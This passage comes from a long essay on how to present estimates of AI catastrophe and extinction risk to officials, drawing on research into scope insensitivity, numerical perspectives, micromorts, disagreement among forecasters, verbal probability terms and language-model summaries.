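People who use these analogies have a good reply to the charge of distortion, which is that a bare number can lead people to neglect a risk. Many people in insurance experiments offered nothing to avoid an unlikely loss, and an official who hears "0.3%" may likewise treat it as zero. If so, making the catastrophe vivid could bring the response closer to what the number justifies. Sunstein makes a similar argument in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, that reminding people of cases in which things went wrong can lead them to protect themselves against a danger they would otherwise ignore. There are no such cases for AI catastrophe, which gives advocates a reason to compare it to a plane crash or Russian roulette.

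The reply is more convincing for small estimates than for Turner's one in three, which few people would round down to zero. It also assumes that the official's first response was too weak. An analogy that adds the same alarm to every estimate would help an official who underreacts to 0.3%, but it would lead one who already takes that risk seriously to overreact.

An experiment could help decide between the two views. Researchers would tell each official that the risk is 0.3%, 3% or 30%, with or without an analogy, and ask how much to spend on prevention. Suppose, to invent some figures, that officials given only the number recommend $10 million, $12 million and $15 million for the three risks. If those also given the analogy recommend $40 million at every level, the analogy has raised concern but made officials even less sensitive to the size of the risk. If they recommend $10 million, $40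 million and $200 million, it has made them more sensitive to it.

If every budget doubled, the experiment would not show whether the analogy had corrected an error, because nobody knows the right amount to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. Researchers would need to test the analogy on a risk with known frequencies and costs, such as flooding, for which they can calculate a reasonable budget. If a vivid analogy moved officials' budgets towards that amount for both low and high flood risks, it would give the advocates some support. If it pushed budgets for small risks well past that amount, Sunstein's warning would look more relevant to AI.

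## Conveying the size of the harm

An official can understand a 10% probability and still have little sense of how much worse eight billion deaths would be than one million. Concern usually grows much more slowly than the number of people harmed, a pattern called *scope insensitivity*. A vivid analogy doesn't correct this, because a crashing aircraft looks the same whether it represents a million deaths or the death of all humanity. Rewriting large numbers can help people tell them apart, but most of the evidence for this concerns money rather than lives.

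### How concern grows with the death toll

Experiments on the senses have long shown that people notice relative changes more than absolute ones. In the twentieth century the psychologist S. S. Stevens described many sensations with a power function:

perceived size = *k* × (actual size)^β,

where *k* is a constant and β is usually below 1. If β is 0.5, a light with four times the intensity looks only twice as bright.

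Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, cite a study that found an exponent (β) of 0.32 relating the deaths in a war to how large the war seemed. At that exponent, doubling the deaths makes a war seem only 25% larger. They write that a war with nine times the deaths seemed about three times as large, but 0.32 implies only about twice. Nobody has shown that the curve continues up to extinction. If it did, 8.2 billion deaths would seem about 18 times as bad as a million, despite being 8,200 times as many.

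In the same study, β rose to 0.99, which is almost exactly proportional, when people read deaths per day instead of deaths per war. For an AI catastrophe short of extinction, a briefer could describe a million deaths over five years as about 550 a day. This works less well for extinction because forecasts rarely specify how long the deaths would take.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues then ran three experiments on saving lives. In the first, 54 students imagined that they were officials of a small country choosing between aid programmes for Rwandan refugees and programmes at home. Clean water would save 4,500 refugees in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000. Students rated their preference from −6 to +6, with positive scores favouring the refugees, and the average was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. Most students understood that the water would save the same number of people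 in either camp, yet 44% said it was better to save them in the smaller one.

In the second experiment, 162 students considered sending a plane with water-purification equipment that would keep 1,500 people alive in a small or large camp. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the benefit at an average of 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to 93% of the small camps and 59% of the large ones. The researchers also varied whether the equipment was certain to work or had a 60% chance of working. The lower chance cut the expected number of lives saved by 40%, but the average rating fell only from 5.67 to 5.33. The students responded weakly to the probability as well as to the number of lives.

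In the third, 165 students decided how many lives a treatment must save to deserve $10 million. About two thirds required more lives when the disease killed more people. They required a median of 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. When the same students later ranked three treatments side by side, with the deaths before and after each one shown, only 16% consistently favoured the treatment that saved the largest proportion of patients. Most favoured the one that saved the most lives. An official comparing AI safety measures would probably benefit from the same layout, with every measure and its reduction in deaths on one page.

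### Mixed results from replications

In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane experiment replicated twice. Camp size accounted for 62% and 24% of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors, compared with 55% in the original. The first experiment failed to replicate three times, and each time people significantly preferred to save lives in the larger camp.

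One possible reason is that the plane scenarios gave percentages. Students read that the plane would increase the proportion of clean water needs met from 5% to 50% in a small camp, or from 5% to 7% in a large one. The second change looks trivial even though it saves as many people. The first experiment instead gave the number of lives saved and the size of the camp. If the percentages were responsible, describing a safety measure as cutting the risk "from 10% to 9.9%" could make it look trivial too. Ziano and colleagues also discuss other explanations, including whether people judge options together or separately and how much they prioritise their own country.

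The usual account of scope insensitivity is therefore too simple. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, argues that people protect a single life vigorously but value it less when it is one of many in danger. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes cases in which people even become less willing to help as the number of victims rises. The replications suggest that the direction of the effect can depend on how the question is asked, so a briefer shouldn't assume that every official will discount a large death toll.

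Experience may also affect how people judge a death toll. The British Academy has published a model in which people compare a toll with others they have come across. Most fatal events kill few people, so people can think of many events with tolls between 5 and 20. They can think of very few between a million and eight billion, so on this account both tolls seem worse than almost anything they know of. The model also predicts that a medium-sized disaster will seem more shocking in a country unused to mass deaths, such as Britain.

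Advocates often respond by focusing on one person. In the post that gives the figure of eight million lives, Gowers imagines believing in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and having to look a one-year-old grandson in the face. This may make the danger feel real, but it doesn't convey its scale, because the same child could die in a catastrophe that killed a million people.

### Rewriting large numbers

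Computer scientists at Microsoft and elsewhere have studied short sentences, which they call *perspectives*, that put a number in familiar terms. Research Live's *BE Bites* gives examples from the best-known experiments: 300 million firearms is about one for every person in the United States, and 400 feet is about the height of a 40-storey building. *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) reports three randomised experiments that tested perspectives with more than 3,200 people. The perspectives substantially improved people's ability to recall numbers they had read, estimate ones they had not, and spot numbers the researchers had altered.

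Spotting a false number takes more than memory. It requires some sense of what size is plausible, and officials need that sense. Joe Biden, as president, once said a Central American programme cost almost $800 billion when it cost $750 million. The mistake is much easier to notice when the cost is divided among 300 million Americans, because the true figure is $2.50 each and the mistaken one is about $2,700.

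*Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) tested whether smaller numbers improve decisions about public spending. In the first experiment, 392 Americans rated the effectiveness of a COVID-19 relief package from 0 to 100. The rating rose by about 36 points when the payment per person increased from $1,200 to $24,000, but by about 10 points when the national package increased from $100 billion to $2 trillion, also a factor of 20. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the national package paid for much more than cheques to individuals.

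Their other experiments compared the same costs in different units. People saw the prices of eight government programmes for three seconds each and then ranked the programmes from memory, with a $5 bonus for a perfect order. In another version, people chose which of two programmes to fund, and half of the pairs differed only in cost.

| What people did | National total | Smaller unit |
|---|---|---|
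| **Ranked programmes by cost (pairs in the right order, out of 28)** | 17.9 | 19.2, in dollars per person |
| **The same task with an unfamiliar unit** | 18.3 | 19.9, in "Capitol domes" of $20 million |
| **Chose the cheaper programme** | 63% | 69%, in dollars per person |

Guessing would put 14 of the 28 pairs in the right order, so the gains are real but modest. The last row is the best evidence that rewriting changes decisions as well as memory. *Too Big to Comprehend?* (2019) reports a similar result for voters, whose support for a spending proposal did not differ between $718 million and $718 billion until the researchers presented the cost differently.

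The most surprising result is that the Capitol dome, an unfamiliar unit, helped about as much as dollars per person. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from having small numbers to compare and does not depend on familiarity. If so, a briefer can use one consistent unit for every figure instead of searching for the perfect comparison.

Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, provide some support for simple rules. They rewrote dollar amounts from news articles by dividing them by the US population, comparing them to objects that crowd workers suggested, or finding a comparison on Wikipedia that suited the topic. For a $100 million purchase by Walmart, the results were about $0.30 per American, the cost of a high-end private jet, and 0.02% of Walmart's annual revenue. People acting as news editors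 liked the per-person figures and the Wikipedia comparisons about equally on average, and preferred both to the crowd's objects. But the study measured preference, which is a poor guide to understanding. Cao and colleagues also cite an experiment on the areas and populations of countries in which comparisons still helped people up to six weeks later, which could matter for an official who reads a briefing long before a vote.

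Rounding is another easy improvement. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) describes an experiment in which readers who saw round numbers later came closer to the exact values than readers who had seen the exact values. "About 8 billion people" is precise enough for most briefings.

All these experiments used money, areas or everyday quantities. Dividing a cost by the population gives a manageable number of dollars per person. Deaths need a different unit, because dividing a million deaths by 8.2 billion people gives 0.00012, which is harder to grasp than a million.

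### A million deaths and $100 billion

The Delphi study's two numerical thresholds for catastrophe, a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, differ substantially in severity, but an official may not realize this without familiar equivalents.

If the world were a town of 8,200 people, each resident would stand for a million people. A million deaths would be one death in the town, and a loss of $100 billion would be a loss of $100,000, or about $12 per resident. The next table adds two other ways of expressing the thresholds, using the US population of 325 million from Cao and colleagues' calculations and the estimate of 140,000 deaths at Hiroshima that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues give.

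| | A million deaths | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **World as a town of 8,200** | One resident dies | Each resident loses $12 |
| **If all the harm fell on the United States** | 1 American in 325 dies | Each American loses about $300 |
| **Familiar reference** | Seven bombings of Hiroshima | A thousand high-end private jets |

Few people would consider the entries in the second column as bad as those in the first. The thresholds equate one death with $100,000, whereas the US Department of Transportation has valued preventing a death at more than $10 million when assessing safety rules. At that value, a million deaths would be at least 100 times as bad as a loss of $100 billion.

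The Delphi scale also equates casualties with different amounts of money at different levels. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses, or about $1 million per casualty, which is ten times the rate at the catastrophic level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria at each level may not be equivalent. They give the example of authoritarian lock-in, which counts as catastrophic but might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths than to one million.

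A briefer therefore shouldn't illustrate a Delphi estimate with Hiroshima alone, because an expert may have been thinking of a financial loss. The illustration should also include harms that have no number, such as the collapse of democracy, which is easy to forget when reading a table of deaths and dollars. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang et al., 2024) argues that people find numbers easier to compare than other information and may fail to consider what the numbers leave out.

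The town keeps every harm in proportion, with 820 deaths standing for a tenth of humanity and 8,200 for extinction, but it reduces a million deaths to one. Absolute comparisons avoid this problem. In 1994, campaigners placed 38,000 pairs of shoes around the US Capitol to represent a year's deaths from gunshots, and a million deaths would need 26 such displays. The best compromise is probably to print the full number first and use the town only to compare events of very different sizes.

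### Extinction and the death of 80% of humanity

The town comparison also leaves out what happens afterwards. If 6,560 of the 8,200 residents die, the other 1,640 can rebuild, which is impossible if everyone dies. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this makes the last step to extinction far worse than the steps before it, and expected most people to disagree.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first difference (between no catastrophe and 80%) or the second (between 80% and 100%) was greater. Choosing the second meant they found extinction uniquely bad. Other groups read different versions, and the table shows the share of each group that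 chose the second difference.

| Version | British public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic question** | 23% | 19% |
| **Zebras die instead of people** | 44% | 35% |
| **People become sterile instead of dying** | 47% | 29% (no significant change) |
| **Reminder of long-term consequences** | 50% | 39% |
| **Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future** | 77% | 67% |

When they read the basic question, 37% of Oxford students found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 24 of 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. A briefer from an AI safety organisation may therefore take for granted a view that the minister doesn't share.

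The first difference is 6.6 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only deaths should choose the first, and these answers are not evidence of scope insensitivity. The two groups disagree about whether the loss of future generations adds to the harm, which is a question of values. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people overlook the long-term consequences and might change their minds on reflection. The reminder raised the share who chose the second difference in both countries, but half or more still did not choose it. The last version worked partly because the promised future had no war or depression.

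No familiar disaster can convey how extinction differs, because every disaster in history left survivors. People remember Hiroshima because others lived to describe it, rebuilt the city and made the bombing a reason to avoid another. Jurkovic's comparison with COVID has the same limit. Multiplying a known disaster gives the right number of deaths (extinction would be nearly 60,000 Hiroshimas) but still suggests that some people would survive. Stating the difference directly is clearer: "There would be no survivors and no later generations." The official can then decide how much that matters.

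### Expected deaths

Expected deaths are useful for comparing a probable event that would kill few people with an improbable one that would kill many, because an official who looked only at the probabilities would worry more about the first. The Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 2% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity. If the first event killed exactly 50 people, it would contribute 31 expected deaths. With today's population, the second would contribute at least 16 million.

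But very different prospects can have the same expected deaths:

| Prospect | Chance that nobody dies | Deaths if it happens | Survivors | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A tenth of humanity certainly dies** | 0% | 820 million | 7.4 billion | 820 million |
| **12.5% chance that 80% die** | 87.5% | 6.6 billion | 1.6 billion | 820 million |
| **10% chance that everyone dies** | 90% | 8.2 billion | None | 820 million |

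Two people can both do the arithmetic correctly and still choose differently between the first and third prospects. Someone who cares most about humanity's survival might choose the first, despite its 820 million certain deaths, while someone who could never accept those deaths might choose the third, which most likely kills nobody. The prospects also call for different policies. A government facing the first would stockpile food and medicine for the survivors, but only prevention helps against extinction.

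The calculation also needs a probability of death, which rules out the Delphi estimates and Christiano's takeover estimate, because both include outcomes that most people would survive.

Gowers's remark was about a 0.1% cut that mathematicians might achieve. If that means 0.1% of the existing risk rather than 0.1 percentage points, the number of lives saved also depends on the forecaster:

| Starting risk of extinction | Cut of 0.1 percentage points | Cut of 0.1% of the risk |
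|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 8.2 million lives | 820,000 lives |
| **0.38%** | 8.2 million lives | 31,000 lives |
| **One in a million** | Impossible | 8 lives |

For someone who believes the lowest estimate, the whole risk amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, so no project could save eight million expected lives by reducing it. If the risk is 0.38%, a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove more than a quarter of it, which is a lot for a mathematics institute to achieve. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher would see the same cut as a small improvement.

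The remark is also conditional on the institute achieving the cut. If the institute has a 1% chance of doing so, the expected number of lives saved falls from 8.2 million to 82,000. Officials may not make this adjustment unless the briefer does it for them, since the students who rated the water-purification plane hardly lowered their scores when it had a 40% chance of failing.

### Micromorts

The decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced the *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death, to help people compare small risks. Driving kills 170 people per million each year, so an average person's risk from driving is 170 micromorts a year. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 equals 3,800 micromorts, or about 49 a year.

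Like Capitol domes, micromorts turn awkward quantities into manageable numbers, and they may help even if nobody has heard of the unit. They are of little use for high estimates, because "10%" is simpler than "100,000 micromorts" for describing a risk of extinction. If an event would kill only some people, the briefer also has to multiply its probability by the share who would die. AIRO's 0.01% chance of a catastrophe within a year is 100 micromorts if everyone would die, but only 10 if a tenth of humanity would.

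The comparison with driving makes extinction look like a minor danger because it leaves out that everyone would die at once. If each of 8.2 billion people faced a separate risk of 49 micromorts a year, about 400,000 people would die every year, and the number would hardly vary. If the same risk came from extinction, nobody would die of it in most years, but each year there would be about a 1 in 20,000 chance that everyone did. The risk per person and the expected deaths are the same in both cases.

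A per-person figure is a fair measure of an individual's own danger, which is why the comparison with the British limit on individual risk works. But it describes one death at a time and leaves out whether anyone else survives, so it can't measure how bad extinction would be for everyone together. A parent who accepts the risk of driving normally expects their children to outlive them, and life insurance, wills and public institutions all depend on somebody surviving.

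### Separate numbers or one product

Showing officials the product of probability and magnitude should change their priorities if they ignored extinction mainly because they hadn't multiplied the two, but the closest evidence is discouraging. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 568 American participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in this multiplication. Most of them answered the practice questions correctly, and the researchers told them to apply the method to what followed.

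The training lowered people's estimates of the chance of extinction this century, from a median of 12% to 5%. As a result, more of them considered extinction too unlikely to be the top priority. The training did not significantly change how likely they thought extinction must be to deserve top priority (a median of 20%, compared with 22% without training). It also did not change how they prioritised extinction against healthcare, education and other issues.

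Another experiment, with 1,000 people, used a comparison with a city to make the scale of extinction clearer. Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million, and said how probable it must be to become society's highest priority. They then answered the same question about extinction. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for people who had not considered the city. The comparison made extinction seem more serious, but it did not change how people divided resources between extinction and other problems.

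Even 9.5% is far higher than expected deaths would justify. The certain death of everyone in a city of a million has the same expected deaths as a 0.012% chance of extinction, or 1 in 8,200. Some of the gap may be reasonable, because people may doubt that governments can reduce the risk, or may care more about present suffering. Coleman and colleagues also found that when they asked about extinction alone, 63% of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked reducing the risk among eight issues, the kind of comparison officials make when they set budgets, it came sixth on average, behind law and order.

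The better default is to give the probability and the magnitude separately, though nobody appears to have compared this directly with giving their product for AI catastrophe. Separate figures let officials challenge the probability without losing sight of the harm, and judge for themselves how bad extinction would be. The product is most useful for comparing measures against the same event, because the deaths then mean much the same thing for each measure. It should come last, alongside the two figures used to calculate it. For Gowers's example, with a starting risk of 10% over ten years, a briefer could write: "This measure would cut the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years from 10% to 9.9%. On average that saves 8.2 million lives, but in practice it would save either everyone or no one."

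## Showing disagreement and uncertainty

A briefer who writes that a measure would cut the risk of extinction "from 10% to 9.9%" has chosen one forecaster's estimate over the others. A familiar comparison makes that choice harder to notice. A minister who hears that extinction is "about as likely as a double six" may assume that the estimate is as well established as the odds of dice.

### Specialists and superforecasters

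The 2022 tournament is old, but it documents the disagreement unusually well. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The gap remained after four months of debate, although the organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since they faced little risk of embarrassment over forecasts of the distant future. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

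The two medians make the groups look more separate than they were. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the spread within each group. A quarter of the specialists answered 12% or more, and a quarter answered 0.25% or less, which is below the typical superforecaster's answer. A quarter of the superforecasters answered 1% or more. The specialists' upper quartile was 48 times their lower quartile, a wide disagreement that the medians don't show.

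### How their short-range forecasts have scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

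| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

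This is a reason to take the specialists more seriously on the pace of AI, but it doesn't show that they are right about extinction. Climate specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and were less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, and such change happened in AI but not in carbon capture.

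Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The institute also found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so a briefer can't use the scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

How much a superforecaster should now raise the 0.38% estimate of extinction risk depends on the reasoning behind it. In an invented example, one superforecaster reached 0.38% by combining a 38% chance of extremely capable AI by 2100 with a 1% chance that such AI would cause extinction. Another combined a 10% chance of such AI with a 3.8% chance that it would cause extinction. If recent progress made extremely capable AI certain, the first estimate would rise to 1% and the second to 3.8%, which is above the specialists' median.

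### What one comparison event hides

The specialists' estimate of 3% is close to the chance of rolling two sixes with two dice (2.8%), and the superforecasters' 0.38% is close to the chance of rolling three sixes with three dice (0.46%). An advocate of strict rules could give one minister the first comparison, and an opponent could give another minister the second. Both would be quoting the same tournament accurately, but neither minister would learn that the other group of forecasters existed.

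A briefer could put the disagreement into the comparison itself. Imagine a single roll of a die on which one face means extinction. Specialists think the die has about 33 faces, superforecasters think it has about 263, and nobody can look at it first. A minister who thought the two groups equally likely to be right would put the chance of extinction at

(0.5 × 3%) + (0.5 × 0.38%) ≈ 1.7%.

Nobody appears to have tested this version. Unlike the ordinary dice comparisons, it shows the minister that the experts disagree about the die. But it still understates the disagreement, because it reduces each group to its median and leaves out everyone who thinks the die has eight faces or a million.

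### Ranges and trust

Briefers sometimes leave out a range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make the audience trust them less. The evidence suggests that the loss of trust is small. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They showed people facts such as unemployment figures with or without a statement of uncertainty. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, if at all, while vague statements that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced it more.

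In 1995, Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic used invented news stories about environmental health risks and found that readers could take an agency's discussion of uncertainty as a sign of both honesty and incompetence. Readers also tended to find very low estimates less credible, which could be a problem for anyone presenting a one-in-a-million estimate of AI risk. Ancker and colleagues identified five findings on whether showing uncertainty affects trust in health information and judged them insufficient for a conclusion.

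Evidence is mixed on whether showing uncertainty makes an event seem likelier. Of twelve findings that compared a single figure with a range or another display of uncertainty, five, including some from Johnson and Slovic, showed that uncertainty made the event seem likelier or more worrying. The other seven showed no difference. In two of the studies, the result depended on whether researchers asked about likelihood or worry. In a separate experiment, a wide interval made the probability seem higher, but a narrow one did not. Readers may pay most attention to the upper end of a range, so "0.25% to 12%" could sound much like "12%".

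That range also means something different from the ranges in most of these studies. A statistical agency's range for unemployment reflects the limits of its survey, and a larger survey would narrow it. The specialists' range covers the middle half of their opinions, and asking more specialists would not necessarily narrow it. A briefer should say "half of the specialists answered between 0.25% and 12%", because an official who reads "3% (0.25–12%)" will probably take the range for a margin of error.

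### Words such as "unlikely"

Giving estimates in words rather than numbers adds a second disagreement, about what the words mean, although it seems to avoid false precision. The European Commission's guidelines for medicine leaflets gave fixed meanings to terms such as "common" and "rare". *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, in which those who read the words thought side effects were far more likely than those who read the equivalent numbers.

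| Term | Official meaning | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% to just under 10% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence that these terms raise perceived likelihood as strong, based on twelve highly credible findings. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten trials and found that "common" raised people's estimates by about 35 percentage points and "rare" by about 10. People who read words were also less willing to take the medicine. Even among people who read numbers, at most half gave the correct probability afterwards.

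The European terms would suit AI badly in any case. They describe how often something happens in a population, and they would label a 3% chance of extinction "common". Words for single events, such as "unlikely", fit better but may be too coarse. On NATO's intelligence scale, anything below 10% is "highly unlikely", so the same term covers the specialists' estimate, the superforecasters' estimate and an estimate of one in a billion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a finer scale, on which 3% is "very unlikely" and 0.38% is "exceptionally unlikely", though few listeners would guess from those terms that the second probability is about an eighth of the first.

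Attaching numbers to the panel's words helps readers understand them. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which David Budescu and colleagues showed readers sentences from the panel's reports. Some readers saw only the words, some could also consult a table of definitions, and others saw the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". Readers understood the words as the panel intended more often when the numbers were in the sentence, and the table was less effective. Later studies found the same result, including one in 24 countries and 17 languages.

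Mandel and Irwin tested whether words are still needed once numbers are given, which those studies did not do. With 1,202 people and NATO's scale, they found that numerical ranges alone worked as well as words and numbers together, and both worked better than words alone. Numerical ranges also made people better at distinguishing high probabilities from low ones. A briefer can therefore leave the words out, which also avoids the advice a phrase can imply. "There is some chance of extinction" draws attention to the danger, while "extinction is unlikely" suggests that the listener can relax, and both could describe 3%.

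### Summaries written by language models

An official may read a language model's summary of a briefing instead of the briefing. If the model replaces the numbers with words, the official has to guess what numbers the words stand for. The systematic review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average. A summary that described the superforecasters' 0.38% as "rare" could therefore make the risk seem about 26 times as high.

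*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities for events such as floods and cancer. The models chose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrases when they saw the same data again, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers. They were considerably worse at describing certainty than likelihood, even when the researchers supplied the summary statistics. This is worrying for AI estimates, where the uncertainty matters as much as the number. However, most of the models were small, and the lowest likelihood tested was 5%, above both of the tournament's medians.

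Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions meant. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. There was weak evidence that the models exaggerated negative words such as "unlikely" more than positive ones. If an official asks a model how worried to be about a "possible" catastrophe, the model may start from a higher probability than the person who wrote "possible" meant.

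Newer models may do better, but a briefer doesn't have to rely on that. Putting each figure in the same sentence as its source, event and period makes a summary less likely to separate them. The briefer can also run the document through the office's summarising tool and check whether the summary includes both groups' figures.

### Should these numbers guide policy at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, think that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI, however well a briefer presents them. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. Their objection is that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and these estimates don't supply one. A forecaster could justify an estimate in three ways:

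- **Past cases.** Insurers can count accidents among similar drivers, but AI has no suitable reference class.
- **A theory.** Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, because the physics is well understood. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, which nobody can model in that way.
- **A track record.** Skill at forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and ordinary scoring may not reveal that someone exaggerates rare risks.

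They support the last point with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another also knows them but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

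A test designed for rare events would need far fewer events. If 1,000 events had true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five should happen, but the second forecaster's answers imply ten, a difference large enough to notice. Researchers can therefore detect when a forecaster habitually exaggerates rare risks. They still can't show that someone who judges rare accidents well also judges AI well, so the argument about reference classes still holds.

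Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and a scoring rule that severely penalizes a forecast of zero may lead uncertain forecasters to give higher estimates. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

Defenders of forecasting reply that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. If a measure costs *C* and removes a share *r* of a risk that would cause a loss *L*, it is worth its cost when the probability is above

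*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. At $10 million for each of 8.2 billion lives, the loss would be $82 quadrillion, which gives these break-even points:

| Cost of the measure | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 820,000 |
| $10 trillion | 0.12% |
| $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output | 1.2% |

An official who rejects the $10 billion measure because of its cost is acting as though the risk were below 1 in 820,000, or as though the measure would not work. The dispute between specialists and superforecasters matters only at the third break-even point in the table, which falls between their median estimates. Both medians are above the first two.

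The reply is weaker against the rest of the argument. The share *r* is as hard to estimate as the risk, and the measure could do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. They also compare such arithmetic to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God however improbable God's existence is. If the loss is large enough, the formula will justify almost any measure. An official can also reject a restriction because the government couldn't justify it to the people it would burden, so the rejection doesn't imply any particular probability of catastrophe.

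They propose choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. One reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop the proposal in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They describe advanced AI as transformative and want society's resilience to become central to managing AI's risks. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can carry out open-ended research, to give early warning of AI's effects. This fits the 2024 essay, which favoured forecasting AI milestones over forecasting extinction.

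If a minister still asks for the number, the essay suggests also reporting the quality of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how much new information could change the estimate. It cites Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that two identical probabilities can call for different decisions if they differ in these ways. For AI, a briefer could write that the evidence is mostly argument and that informed opinion differs by a factor of ten or more, and list the test results that would change the forecasters' minds.

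### Three layouts for one disagreement

Suppose that a minister would support a costly rule only if the risk of extinction by 2100 were above 1%. The briefer can present the tournament's results in three ways:

| Layout | What the minister reads | What the minister can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **One average** | "About 1.7%" | The risk is high enough for the rule |
| **Two figures with sources** | "AI specialists: 3%. Superforecasters: 0.38%." | The decision depends on which group is right |
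| **Order-of-magnitude bands** | "AI specialists: 1–10%. Superforecasters: 0.1–1%." | The same, and nobody knows either figure precisely |

An average is useful when a calculation needs a single input. On the tournament's short-range questions, the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast. But if forecasters share a bias, their average will have it too, and the average also depends on how it is calculated. The ordinary mean of 3% and 0.38% is 1.7%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.1%. For two forecasters who say 10% and one in a million, the ordinary mean is 5% and the geometric mean is 0.03%. A briefer who reports only one of these means has made a choice that largely determines the estimate, without telling the minister.

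A minister who is given two figures with their sources can ask why the groups disagree and what would change their minds, but may also pick the more convenient figure. People may also react differently to experts who disagree than to experts who share the same uncertainty. In a 2011 study, Laure Cabantous and colleagues asked American insurers to price cover when experts either agreed on a range or gave conflicting exact figures. The insurers tended to charge more when the experts disagreed about floods or hurricanes, but less when they disagreed about house fires. If officials react to AI as the insurers did to floods, two figures will prompt more caution than a range would.

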